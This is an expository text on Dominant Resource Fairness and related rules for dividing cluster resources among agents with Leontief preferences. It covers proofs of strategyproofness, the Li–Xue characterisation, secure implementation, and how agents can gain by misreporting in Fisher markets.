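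Strategyproofness ensures that lying never helps the liar, but some lies leave the liar no worse off. For example, agent 2 could claim to need three times as much memory as it does and report (1, 1/2). Total demand for memory would then be 3/2, the same as for CPUs, so the common share would stay at 2/3. Agent 2 would get 6 gigabytes instead of 2 and still run 2 tasks.

In an earlier example, a user got the whole cluster of 100 CPUs and 100 gigabytes by claiming to need 2 CPUs per task instead of 1. That lie also fails under DRF. Memory is still the good with the largest total demand, so each user still gets 50 gigabytes and runs 25 tasks. The liar only gets 25 extra CPUs that it can't use.

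The proof treats tasks as divisible and the cluster as one large machine. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) shows that users can gain by lying when the scheduler hands out whole tasks. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) adapts the rule to many unequal machines. A later section covers both problems. The proof also doesn't depend on giving everybody the same share, and the next section describes the wider family of rules that includes DRF.

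### Efficiency and fairness

The other three properties need only short arguments when every agent needs some of every good.

DRF is efficient because some good always runs out and every agent uses all it holds of that good. An agent could gain only by getting more of it from another agent, who would then lose. Gutman and Nisan observe that efficiency is generally easy to achieve with Leontief preferences, because it is enough that no agent receives goods it has no use for and no useful goods are left over.

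The sharing incentive holds because no demand exceeds 1. With n agents, the total demand for any good is therefore at most n, so x is at least 1/n. It equals 1/n only if some good is a dominant resource for every agent. In Lou and Luo's example, three agents have demand vectors (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). The total demand for the first good is 11/5, so each agent gets 5/11 of its dominant resource instead of the guaranteed 1/3.

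The same pattern appeared when Ghodsi and colleagues built DRF into Mesos, a system that lets several computing frameworks share a cluster, and ran it on rented Amazon machines. When one user needed mainly memory and the other mainly CPUs, each held about 70 per cent of its dominant resource. When both needed mainly CPUs, each held about half of the CPUs.

DRF is envy-free because no agent holds more than x of any good. Another agent's bundle therefore contains at most x of the good that agent i needs most, so it would give agent i a utility of at most x, which agent i already has. These guarantees have made DRF a standard benchmark for dividing several resources, although it can produce much less total welfare than the best possible allocation, as discussed in a later section.

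### When some agents don't need every good

Many jobs need only some of the goods in a cluster. Replacing a tiny demand with zero can change the outcome a great deal. Parkes and colleagues illustrate this with two goods and three agents. Agent 1 has the demand vector (1, ε), where ε is a tiny positive number, and agents 2 and 3 have (ε, 1). Total demand is highest for good 2, at 2 + ε, so each agent gets about half of its dominant resource. About half of good 1 is left over, but agent 1 cannot use it without a little more of good 2, which has run out.

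If ε is zero instead, good 2 runs out once everyone has received half of their dominant resource, but agent 1 doesn't need good 2. Stopping there would be inefficient, since agent 1 could use the other half of good 1 without hurting anybody. An efficient rule must therefore give agent 1 all of good 1, while the others stay at 1/2.

Agent 1 cannot exploit this jump by claiming to need no good 2 when it really needs ε of it. It would get all of good 1 but none of good 2, and with Leontief preferences its utility would be zero.

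The extended version of DRF that Parkes and colleagues define works in rounds:

1. All agents' shares of their dominant resources rise together until some good runs out.
2. Every agent that needs this good stops, and keeps what it has.
3. The remaining agents' shares rise together again until another good runs out, and so on until nobody is left.

Each round uses up at least one good and stops at least one agent, so there are never more rounds than goods or agents. In *Fair Division 2*, Shah describes the result as a leximin allocation, which makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. If every agent needs every good, everyone stops in the first round and the rule is the same as before. Some authors avoid the extra rounds by allowing only positive demands. Lou and Luo, for instance, treat a zero demand as the limit of shrinking positive demands, which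 would leave agent 1 at 1/2 in the example above.

The extended rule is still efficient, because an agent stops only when a good it needs has run out. It keeps the sharing incentive, because everyone reaches a dominant share of at least 1/n in the first round. It also remains envy-free. If another agent went on longer than agent i, it doesn't need the good whose shortage stopped agent i, so its bundle contains none of that good and is worthless to agent i. If the other agent stopped earlier or at the same time, it has no more of agent i's dominant resource than agent i does.

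Parkes and colleagues also cover agents who contributed different amounts to the cluster. The rule calculates the utility each agent could reach with its own contribution, then raises all these utilities by the same factor. Suppose agent 1 in the cluster of 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes contributed three quarters of both goods and agent 2 contributed a quarter. Alone they would reach utilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Memory runs out when both utilities have grown by a factor of 24/19, to about 0.95 and 0.32. The factor is never below 1, because the agents could always keep their own contributions, so this version is individually rational. The proof rules out gains only from lies about proportions, so the contributions have to be public knowledge.

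### Coalitions

Ghodsi and colleagues claimed strategyproofness without requiring all demands to be positive. Parkes and colleagues consider the original proof too loose when some demands are zero, and replace it with a proof of a stronger result. The extended rule is group-strategyproof in the weaker sense, so no coalition can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

The proof compares the outcome when the coalition is honest with the outcome when it lies. We can think of the common share as a level that rises from zero through all the rounds. Let L be the level at which the first good that any member needs runs out under honest reports. Let L′ be the level at which the first good that any member claims to need runs out under the false reports. Below both levels, the lies make no difference. Any good that runs out there is one that no member needs or claims to need, so only the outsiders'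 reports decide when it runs out.

Suppose L′ is no higher than L. A member who claimed to need the good that ran out must stop at L′, so they hold at most L′ of their true dominant resource. They would have held at least L by reporting honestly, so they do not gain by lying.

Suppose instead that L′ is higher than L, and let r be the good that runs out at L when everybody is honest. With the false reports, the outsiders who need r are no worse off at level L than before, and some may go on rising, so together they take at least as much of r as before. That leaves no more of r for the members who truly need it, so at least one of them gets no more of r than it got by being honest. That member doesn't gain, because it was already using all the r it had.

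In both cases, at least one member of the coalition does no better than by telling the truth. A single liar is a coalition of one, so the argument also proves ordinary strategyproofness when some demands are zero.

The theorem does not prevent one agent from helping another at no cost to itself. Parkes and colleagues give an example with five agents and three goods, which could be CPUs, memory and network bandwidth:

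| Agent | Demand vector (CPUs, memory, bandwidth) | Utility if all are honest | Utility if agent 1 reports (0, 1, 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If everyone is honest, the total demands are 2 for CPUs, 3 for memory and 2¼ for bandwidth. Memory runs out when all the shares reach 1/3, and agents 1, 4 and 5 stop. A third of the CPUs and a quarter of the bandwidth remain. Agents 2 and 3 divide the remaining CPUs equally, so each gains another 1/6 and ends at 1/2.

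Suppose agent 1, which needs only memory, also claims to need bandwidth, in the amount 3/4. Total demand for bandwidth rises to 3, so bandwidth runs out at the same time as memory. Agent 3 needs a little bandwidth, so it has to stop at 1/3. Agent 2 takes all the remaining CPUs and reaches 2/3. Agent 1 still has its third of the memory, along with a quarter of the bandwidth, which it can't use.

Agent 3 loses exactly the 1/6 that agent 2 gains. The coalition of agents 1 and 2 does not contradict the theorem, because agent 1 gains nothing, but it violates the stronger version of group-strategyproofness. If agent 2 can compensate agent 1 outside the rule, both may end up better off.

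Agent 1 needs good information to do this safely. If it claims a bandwidth demand of 5/8 or less, enough bandwidth remains for agent 3 to take its half of the spare CPUs, and the lie has no effect. If it claims more than 3/4, bandwidth runs out before memory does, and agent 1 stops below 1/3. The lie helps agent 2 without hurting agent 1 only if the claim falls between these two numbers, which depend on the other agents' reports.

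This kind of collusion works only when some agent needs none of some good. Here, the shortage that agent 1 creates stops agent 3 but not agent 2, who needs no bandwidth. If every agent needs some of every good, the first good to run out stops everybody at the same level x, and there is no second round in which one agent could rise above x.

The stronger version of group-strategyproofness then follows from the two cases of the original proof. If a coalition's lies lower x or leave it unchanged, no member can end up above x, so nobody gains. If the lies raise x, the outsiders take more of the good that used to run out, so at least one member gets less of it and loses. If the coalition includes all the agents, there are no outsiders, but the honest outcome was efficient, so no agent can gain unless another loses.

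If we replace the zeros in the five-agent example with tiny positive demands, memory runs out when everyone has about 1/3, and all five agents stop there whether or not agent 1 claims to need bandwidth. Agent 2 no longer benefits from the lie, but it ends up with about 1/3 instead of the 1/2 it gets in the original example when everyone is honest.

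## Which other rules are safe from lying?

Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) makes every agent exactly as well off as it would be with the same fraction of the total supply of every good. The proof that nobody gains by lying does not depend on using the total supply as the reference bundle. In *Egalitarian Division under Leontief Preferences*, Li and Xue (2013) describe a large family of rules under which nobody gains by lying, and prove that no other rule has all the properties these rules share.

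### A different reference bundle

To build another rule of this kind, choose a reference bundle e without looking at the reports, and multiply it by a common scale λ. Each agent receives the smallest bundle that it likes as much as λe. The scale then rises until some good runs out. An agent with demand vector d would get utility

λ × min eᵣ/dᵣ

from the scaled reference, so it receives d multiplied by this number. If e is the total supply, every eᵣ is 1. The minimum is then also 1, because the largest entry of d is 1, so every agent reaches utility λ, and this is DRF.

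In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, the reference (1, 1/2) means 9 CPUs and 9 gigabytes. Agent 1, with demand vector (1/2, 1), gets utility λ/2 from the reference scaled by λ, because memory limits it. Agent 2, with (1, 1/6), gets λ. Together they use λ/4 + λ of the CPUs, so CPUs run out at λ = 0.8, and the utilities are 0.4 and 0.8. A reference with a larger share of memory than of CPUs favours agent 1.

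| Reference (CPUs, memory) | Agent 1's utility | Agent 1's tasks | Agent 2's utility | Agent 2's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), which is DRF | 0.67 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (1, 1/2) | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| (1/2, 1) | 0.92 | 4.2 | 0.46 | 1.4 |

Agent 1 does badly with the reference (1, 1/2), but it would do worse by lying. If it claims to need as many CPUs as memory and reports (1, 1), its utility falls from 0.4 to 0.33. If it understates its need for CPUs and reports (1/4, 1), its utility falls to 0.22.

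The rule does not satisfy the sharing incentive, however, since an equal split would give agent 1 a utility of 0.5. Every reference bundle that is not proportional to the total supply has this problem. If one agent wants all goods equally and another wants them in the reference proportions, the first always gets less than half. With the reference (1, 1/2), these two agents get 1/3 and 2/3. Among the rules with a reference bundle, only DRF guarantees every agent the value of an equal share.

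### Any common ranking of bundles

Li and Xue define an even more general class, the generalized egalitarian rules. Society chooses a benchmark preference, a continuous ranking of all possible bundles in which more of every good ranks higher. Each agent gets goods in its own proportions, and all the agents' bundles rank equally in the benchmark, at the highest level the supply allows. A reference bundle e corresponds to the benchmark that scores a bundle x by the largest of the ratios xᵣ/eᵣ.

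Another benchmark, the sum of an agent's shares of all the goods, gives asset fairness. Gutman and Nisan get a similar family of rules by replacing the largest share in DRF with any norm, a measure of the size of a vector. They also give a fast algorithm for finding these allocations.

If every agent needs some of every good, the proof that nobody gains by lying under DRF carries over, with the benchmark level in place of the common share. If a lie raises the level, the others take more of every good. That leaves the liar less of the good that runs out under honest reports, so the liar is worse off. If a lie doesn't raise the level, the liar can't gain either, because it would need more of every good than it got by being honest, and the benchmark would rank that bundle above the old level. The argument extends to coalitions, as it does for DRF.

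A review of *Egalitarian division under Leontief preferences* (2014) links these rules to an idea of equal opportunity that William Thomson proposed in 1983. We can think of all agents as choosing from the same menu, which contains every bundle up to a certain level in the benchmark. The menu grows until the agents' choices use up some good. With a reference bundle, the menu contains every bundle that fits inside a scaled copy of it. With asset fairness, the menu contains every bundle an agent could buy with a fixed budget if the whole supply of each good cost the same. No agent envies another, because every other agent's bundle was also on the menu.

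### The characterisation theorem

Li and Xue consider only non-wasteful rules. They prove that such a rule has all seven properties in the table if and only if it is a generalized egalitarian rule.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a rule that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Nobody can gain unless somebody loses | Give everybody half of their DRF bundle |
| Group-strategyproofness | No coalition gains by lying | Favour whoever's reported mixture keeps the most hardware busy |
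| Anonymity | If two agents swap reports, they swap bundles | Serve agent 1 first and let the others share what is left |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another agent's bundle | Serve first whoever reports the smallest need for memory |
| Resource monotonicity | If the supply grows, nobody loses | Change the reference bundle whenever the supply changes |
| Population monotonicity | If new agents arrive, nobody already there gains | Equalise CPUs among two agents but memory among three |
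| Consistency | If some agents leave with their bundles and the rule divides the rest again, the others get the same as before | Use one benchmark for two agents and another for three |

A newcomer can help an existing agent under the rule that equalises CPUs among two agents and memory among three. With the two agents, the rule gives the CPU-heavy agent a utility of 0.46. If a second CPU-heavy agent arrives, the rule switches to equalising memory, which CPU-heavy agents hardly need, and the first one's utility rises to 0.48.

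With a fixed benchmark, the common level cannot rise when new agents arrive, because they take some of the goods. It cannot fall when the supply grows, because the old allocation is still possible. When some agents leave with their bundles, the remaining goods let the others stay at exactly the old level.

Parkes and colleagues note that a technical assumption leaves DRF itself outside Li and Xue's results. Regardless of that assumption, DRF cannot have all seven properties, because it measures shares of the current supply, so its reference bundle changes when the supply changes. Suppose the cluster's memory doubles from 18 to 36 gigabytes. Each task of agent 1 now uses a ninth of both resources, so its demand vector becomes (1, 1), while agent 2 still needs mainly CPUs. The common share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Agent 1 goes from 3 tasks to 4.5, and agent 2 falls from 2 to 1.5, so the extra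 memory hurts agent 2 even though it uses little memory. If the rule had kept 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes as its reference, the agents would still run 3 and 2 tasks.

But for any given supply, DRF is the same as a rule with a fixed reference bundle, and lies don't change the supply. So DRF's failure of resource monotonicity doesn't let anyone gain by lying about their proportions.

Li and Xue also assume that every agent needs some of every good, a restriction that the extended version of DRF avoids.

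The characterisation also holds for generalized Leontief preferences, where the ideal proportions may change as an agent gets more. Gutman and Nisan give the example of agents whose need for bandwidth grows with the square of the number of CPUs. The proof of strategyproofness still works because such an agent gains only by getting more of every good.

### Unequal claims and private property

Some agents may deserve more than others, for example because they paid more. Li and Xue's agent-specific rules give each agent its own benchmark and raise all agents to the same level relative to their benchmarks. Such a rule might let agent 1's dominant share rise twice as fast as agent 2's. If both have the same demands, they end up with dominant shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so agent 2 envies agent 1. These rules keep all the properties in the table except anonymity and envy-freeness. The proof of strategyproofness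 is unchanged because each agent's benchmark does not depend on its report.

Parkes and colleagues also describe a family of weighted versions of DRF by Friedman and colleagues. The weights produce different rules for agents with equal claims, and do not represent what agents deserve. If every agent needs every good, the versions that meet some further technical conditions are group-strategyproof.

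In Li and Xue's endowment-specific rules, agents own the goods from the start. Under the benchmarks, agents count as equal when each has just enough to be as well off as it would be with its own goods. One simple rule of this kind uses each agent's endowment as its reference bundle, like the version of DRF for agents who contributed different amounts to the cluster.

In the example of preset prices, agent 1 owns (8, 2) and wants equal amounts of the two goods, while agent 2 owns (2, 8) and wants three units of good 2 for every unit of good 1. Alone, agent 1 can use (2, 2) and agent 2 can use (2, 6). Together they would use 8 of the 10 units of good 2, so the rule can scale both bundles up by a factor of 1.25, to (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5). Both agents are as well off as after trading at a price of 1. The rule leaves the 5 surplus units of good 1 unallocated, whereas agent 1 keeps them after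 trading.

These rules are efficient, group-strategyproof, anonymous and individually rational. According to the review, they are also consistent. Li and Xue's characterisation does not extend to the agent-specific or endowment-specific rules, so other rules may have the same properties.

### When everybody lies and nobody loses by it

Under a strategyproof rule, telling the truth is always a best reply, but it may not be the only one. Agents might therefore settle on a Nash equilibrium with false reports, where no agent can gain by changing its own report alone.

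DRF has such equilibria. Suppose both agents in the cluster report (1, 1), claiming to need CPUs and memory equally. Each gets half of everything and has a utility of 1/2, although both would have 2/3 if they were honest. If agent 1 alone switches to the truth, memory still runs out at a common share of 1/2. If agent 2 alone switches, CPUs run out at the same share, so neither agent gains by switching alone.

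Every rule with the sharing incentive has this equilibrium. An agent that reports (1, 1) must get at least half of each good, which leaves at most half of each for the other agent, whatever the other agent reports. But an agent that reports honestly always gets at least the value of an equal share, so no equilibrium can leave an agent with less.

Preset-price trading can fail in a similar way. If both traders claim that their endowments already have the proportions they want, they don't trade. Neither trader can start a trade alone, because the amount traded is the smaller of the two amounts they ask for. They stay at utilities of 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.25 and 0.75.

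A rule achieves *secure implementation* if honesty is always a best reply and every Nash equilibrium gives the outcome the rule would choose for the true preferences. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato introduced the idea in 2007. Nishizaki describes it as a benchmark for designing rules that work well in laboratory experiments. Few rules achieve it. For example, when people with single-peaked preferences vote on a shared outcome, only dictatorial rules do.

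### How much influence a harmless lie may have

Whether a rule has bad equilibria depends on what an agent can change without affecting its own utility. Economists use several conditions to limit this influence:

- *Non-bossiness*: an agent cannot change another agent's bundle without changing its own.
- *Welfare non-bossiness*: an agent cannot change another agent's utility without changing its own.
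- *Strong non-bossiness*: an agent cannot change anybody's bundle, including its own, without changing its own utility.

Ordinary non-bossiness demands little of a non-wasteful rule, because an agent that receives something always changes its own bundle when it reports different proportions.

*On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) studies house allocation when agents may be indifferent between some houses. It proves that a rule is group-strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and welfare non-bossy, and that ordinary non-bossiness cannot replace welfare non-bossiness in this result. The five-agent example of collusion therefore shows that the extended version of DRF is not welfare non-bossy.

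If every agent needs every good, DRF is welfare non-bossy but not strongly non-bossy. In the earlier cluster example, when the CPU-heavy agent exaggerates its need for memory, its own bundle changes but nobody's utility does.

Nishizaki proves that strategyproofness, non-wastefulness and strong non-bossiness together are enough for secure implementation. The idea is easiest to see if every agent always gets something:

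1. Under a non-wasteful rule, a false report gives the agent a different bundle from the one it would get by being honest.
2. By strong non-bossiness, a different bundle means a different utility.
3. By strategyproofness, that utility must be lower.

Honesty is therefore the only best reply, whatever the others report, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest. An agent that gets nothing when it is honest also gets nothing when it lies, and by non-bossiness its lies then don't change what the others get.

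The theorem needs all three conditions. Preset-price trading and DRF are both strategyproof but have bad equilibria. Preset-price trading is strongly non-bossy but wasteful, while DRF is non-wasteful but not strongly non-bossy.

To show that strategyproofness is also necessary, Nishizaki constructs a rule for two agents that usually hands out goods only if both can share the entire supply in the proportions they report. If no such division exists, both get nothing. If both report exactly the proportions of the supply, each gets half. Suppose both truly want the proportions of the supply, but both claim to want relatively more of good 2. Both get nothing, even if one of them switches to the truth.

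Asset fairness satisfies all three conditions when every agent needs every good, because its benchmark ranks bundles with more of any one good higher. An agent therefore can't claim extra memory without getting less of other goods. In the cluster, asset fairness gives honest agents utilities of 0.56 and 0.72. If both report (1, 1), each gets 1/2, but agent 1 can now raise its utility to 4/7 by reporting truthfully, so the false reports are no longer an equilibrium.

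Asset fairness does not guarantee everyone an outcome at least as good as an equal split (the sharing incentive), and no efficient rule can combine this guarantee with secure implementation, which protects against bad equilibria. Under any rule with the sharing incentive, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims to need all goods equally and gets an equal split. Secure implementation would require this to be the right outcome whatever people's true preferences are, but an equal split is usually inefficient.

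### Rules with a reference bundle when goods can replace one another

Egalitarian-equivalent rules, which make every agent as well off as a common reference bundle would, are easy to manipulate if agents can substitute one good for another. Hayashi gives an example with 2 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2. Agent A values a unit of good 1 twice as much as a unit of good 2, and agent B values them equally. The reference bundle contains equal amounts of both goods.

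The efficient egalitarian-equivalent division gives A 9/7 units of good 1, and gives B the remaining 5/7 and all of good 2. Each is as well off as with 6/7 of a unit of each good. If A claims to value good 1 barely more than good 2, A appears to need more of good 1 to be as well off as B. The rule then gives A almost 3/2 units of good 1, and the extra comes out of B's share.

Giving up efficiency does not help much. Hayashi proves that when there are more agents than goods, equal division is the only rule that is strategyproof, non-bossy and egalitarian-equivalent. The proof starts with any other division and changes the agents' preferences in ways that cannot alter what the rule gives them. Egalitarian equivalence requires a reference bundle that every agent finds exactly as good as their own. This sets one condition per agent, but the bundle has only one coordinate per good. When there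 are more agents than goods, the changes can therefore make it impossible for any bundle to meet all the conditions.

This argument fails for a non-wasteful rule with Leontief preferences, because changing an agent's preferred proportions also changes the bundle they receive. Li and Xue's rules can therefore be strategyproof and egalitarian-equivalent without always dividing everything equally.

Hayashi's theorem also fails for two agents with ordinary preferences. If they start from an equal split and trade at a preset price, neither envies the other, which for two agents guarantees that a common reference bundle exists. Hayashi leaves open whether the theorem holds for three or more agents when there are at least as many goods as agents. It is also unknown whether it holds when the rule must handle both Leontief and ordinary preferences.

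## Which efficient rules can be manipulated, and by how much?

Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) compares agents by a standard that their reports can't change. Other rules compare them by market prices, which depend on the reports. The best known of these, competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, gives every agent the same amount of artificial money to buy goods with. With Leontief preferences it is efficient, envy-free and equivalent to the Nash product rule, but agents can gain by lying.

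### Equal incomes and the Nash product

In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, agent 1 needs relatively more memory, with demand vector (1/2, 1), and agent 2 needs relatively more CPU, with (1, 1/6). Suppose each agent has one unit of money that is useless outside this market, all the CPUs together cost 1.8, and all the memory costs 0.2. For agent 1, a utility of 1 costs 1.8/2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so it can afford a utility of 10/11. For agent 2, a utility of 1 costs 1.8 + 0.2/6 = 11/6, so it can afford 6/11. Together they buy 5/11 + 6/11 of the CPUs and 10/11 + 1/11 of the memory, which is the whole supply of both.

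Economists call this model a Fisher market. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) defines prices as being in equilibrium if every agent buys the best bundle it can afford and every good either sells out or is free. An agent could take more of a free good than it needs without changing anyone's utility. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) rules this out by assuming that agents take goods in exactly the proportions they want.

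The equilibrium also maximises the product of the agents' utilities. Suppose another feasible allocation gives an agent utility v instead of u. At the equilibrium prices, a Leontief agent spends its one unit of money to reach u, so it would need v/u units to reach v. The whole supply costs n units, the total money of the n agents, so the ratios v/u add up to at most n. Numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so the other allocation cannot have a larger product of utilities.

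Eisenberg and Gale discovered the connection in 1959 for agents who can substitute goods at constant rates. Brandt and colleagues recount that Eisenberg extended it in 1961 to all utilities that double when the bundle doubles, including Leontief utilities. Codenotti and Varadarajan later wrote the Leontief case as an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly, although the exact solution may involve irrational numbers.

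The rule has the sharing incentive, because each agent has exactly enough money to buy an equal share of every good. It is envy-free, because any agent could have bought any other agent's bundle. It also satisfies bottleneck-based fairness, which DRF can violate. That standard gives an agent with a claim to half the cluster a justified complaint if it gets less than half of every good that runs out. Gutman and Nisan showed that no agent has such a complaint in a market equilibrium. Only goods that run out have positive prices, so an agent with less than half of each could not have spent half of the money. In this cluster, only the CPUs run out under DRF, and agent 1 gets a third of them, so it has a justified complaint.

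Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta write that the inventors of DRF acknowledged that the market outcome would be preferable in their setting if users could not manipulate it.

### A profitable lie

Suppose agent 2 claims to need four times as much memory as it does and reports (1, 2/3). The equilibrium prices become 0 for the CPUs and 2 for the memory, so each agent can afford half the memory. Agent 1 then needs a quarter of the CPUs, and agent 2 takes the rest for free. Agent 2's utility rises from 6/11 to 3/4, a gain of 37.5 per cent. It runs 2.25 tasks instead of 1.64 and uses only a quarter of the memory it holds. Agent 1's utility falls from 10/11 to 1/2.

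Agent 2's lie works because it makes memory, agent 1's main good, expensive. When both agents are honest, memory is cheap, so agent 1 spends 82 per cent of its money on CPUs, competing with agent 2 for them. The false report raises the price of memory until agent 1 has to spend all its money on it. Agent 1 can then afford less memory, so it can use fewer CPUs. Agent 2 pays for memory it doesn't need, but the fall in the price of CPUs more than makes up for this.

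| Memory agent 2 claims to need | Price of all CPUs | Price of all memory | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 1/6, the truth | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Any claim between 1/6 and 11/12 gives agent 2 more than the truth does, so it does not need to calculate the best lie exactly. Once the claim reaches 2/3, the price of CPUs cannot fall any further, and a larger claim only reduces the amount agent 2 receives.

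No lie can give agent 2 a utility above 3/4. Agent 1 has half the money, so it can always afford half of everything and reach a utility of at least 1/2. This means it always takes at least a quarter of the CPUs, leaving at most 3/4 for agent 2. Under DRF, the same lie would lower agent 2's utility from 2/3 to 0.6.

Agent 1 can also gain slightly by exaggerating its need for CPUs. Its best lie is to report (6/11, 1), which raises its utility from 10/11 to 11/12. Agent 2 can lose only a little, because its utility under honest reporting, 6/11, is already close to the 1/2 that its money guarantees.

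### The limit on one agent's gain

In *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?*, Chen, Deng and Zhang measure how much an agent can gain by lying with the *incentive ratio*, the highest utility the agent can reach by lying divided by its utility when honest, in the worst case over the other agents' reports. A strategyproof rule has an incentive ratio of 1. For Fisher markets with Leontief buyers, who may have different amounts of money, they prove that the ratio is always below 2 but can come arbitrarily close to it. Buyers never gain by reporting less money than they have.

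The proof reduces every market to one with two buyers and two goods, where a short argument is enough. It merges all the honest buyers into one and keeps only two goods, and neither step lowers the largest possible gain. Suppose the goods are CPUs and memory, the liar truly needs (1, a), the other buyer reports (b, 1), and the liar has a fraction e of all the money.

1. The other buyer can always afford a utility of 1 − e, so it always takes at least b(1 − e) of the CPUs. Lying therefore gives the liar a utility of at most 1 − b(1 − e), which equals (1 − b) + be.
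2. Honesty gives the liar at least e, because it can afford that fraction of everything.
3. If the CPUs run out under honest reports, honesty also gives the liar at least 1 − b. The other buyer's utility cannot exceed 1, so it uses at most b of the CPUs and leaves the rest.
4. If the CPUs don't run out, they are free, and the liar spends all its money on a fraction e of the memory. No lie can get it more memory than that, so no lie helps.

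In the third case, the honest utility is at least 1 − b and larger than be. The lie therefore yields less than twice the honest utility.

When two agents have equal money, the same inequalities limit the gain to 50 per cent, so agent 2's gain of 37.5 per cent is fairly close to the worst case. Only an agent with very little money can gain nearly 100 per cent by lying. In one of the examples that Chen, Deng and Zhang use to show that the bound is tight, the first agent has 4 per cent of the money and needs almost nothing but CPUs. The second needs 0.96 units of CPUs for every unit of memory, both measured as fractions of the supply. The first agent gets 4 per cent of the CPUs if it reports honestly and 7.7 per cent if it claims to need about half as much memory as CPUs.

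In some markets, nobody can gain by misreporting. If every agent needs the same good most, only that good has a positive price, and each agent gets a share of it in proportion to its money. With equal money, this is also the DRF outcome.

In *Incentive ratio*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested random lies in random markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods. They drew 1,000 lies for each market and often found none that helped the liar. The largest gain in any market was 15 per cent of the liar's utility. They conclude that buyers have little reason to lie, especially since finding the best lie requires knowing everybody else's reports and money. But random lies are a weak test, because a liar could exaggerate its need for the goods that others want most. A limit on the liar's gain also doesn't limit the others' losses. In the cluster, agent 2 gains 0.20 and agent 1 loses 0.41.

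### Agents who own goods instead of money

The limit of 2 depends on every agent having a fixed amount of money. In an exchange economy, agents bring goods instead, so their wealth depends on prices. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) shows that the incentive ratio then has no upper limit for Leontief, Cobb–Douglas or linear preferences.

In Polak's Leontief example, two agents need two goods in equal amounts, and the supplies are equal too, so many prices are equilibrium prices. Polak compares a bad equilibrium for agent 1 with a good one, but agent 1 makes the same report in both, so the example does not contain a lie.

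A small change to the example makes lying profitable. Suppose agent 1 owns 90 per cent of the CPUs and 10 per cent of the memory, and agent 2 owns the rest. Agent 1 needs (0.9, 1) and agent 2 needs (1, 1). If both are honest, memory runs out first and the price of CPUs is zero, so agent 1 can afford only the 10 per cent of the memory that it already owns, and its utility is 0.1. If agent 1 claims to need (1, 0.9), CPUs run out first and memory is free. Agent 1 then keeps its CPUs, takes 81 per cent of the memory and gets a utility of 0.81, while agent 2's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If we make the initial shares more unequal and the needs more similar, lying can multiply agent 1's utility by as large a factor as we like.

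Preset-price trading prevents this kind of lie for two agents and two goods, because no report can change the price.

### When everybody lies

If agent 2 can gain by lying, agent 1 can respond with a lie of its own. In the cluster with equal money, suppose the agents take turns, each choosing its best report against the other's latest one:

| Latest change | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
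|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Agent 2 reports (1, 2/3) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Agent 1 reports (3/4, 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 reports (1, 4/5) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Agent 1 reports (5/6, 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With each new lie, an agent claims to need more of the other agent's main good, and each lie gains the agent less than the one before. Both agents' reports approach (1, 1), and their utilities approach 1/2, which is what an equal split would give them.

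*The Fisher Market Game* (Brânzei, Chen and colleagues) studies markets in which every buyer chooses its report strategically. With Leontief buyers, everyone claiming to need all goods equally is always a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as under any rule with the sharing incentive. With two buyers, every equilibrium gives them the same utilities as this one. In the cluster, both agents would be better off if both reported honestly.

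DRF has the same equilibrium, but there nobody has a reason to start lying.

The loss grows with the number of agents. Suppose n agents have equal amounts of money, and each needs a different good and almost nothing else. If they are honest, each gets nearly all of its good and a utility close to 1. In one equilibrium, they all claim to need every good equally, so each gets 1/n of every good and a utility of 1/n. No equilibrium can be worse, because an agent can always secure a utility of 1/n. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that the geometric mean of utilities in the worst equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome by a factor of n, but not by more. The geometric mean ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does.

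They also study the *trading post*, which can avoid the loss without asking agents for their preferences. Each agent divides its money among the goods, and each good is split among the bidders in proportion to their bids. In the cluster, agent 1 can bid 9/11 of its money on CPUs and 2/11 on memory, while agent 2 bids 54/55 on CPUs and 1/55 on memory. These bids lead to the honest market outcome. Neither agent can gain by changing its bids, because it would get more of one good but less of the other, and it needs both.

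Under the market rule, agent 2 can hurt agent 1 by misreporting, because this changes how the rule spends agent 1's money. At a trading post, agent 1 places its own bids and agent 2 can't move them, so agent 2 would have to spend its own money to make memory more expensive.

If all the market prices are positive, every equilibrium of the trading post gives agents the same utilities as the market would if they reported honestly. If some good would be free in the market, there may be no equilibrium, because agents keep cutting their bids for that good. A tiny minimum bid ensures that an equilibrium exists and brings the geometric mean of the utilities as close to the maximum as the designer wants. But the trading post is not strategyproof, because an agent's best bids depend on what the others bid, so agents have to predict one another's behaviour or adjust their bids over time.

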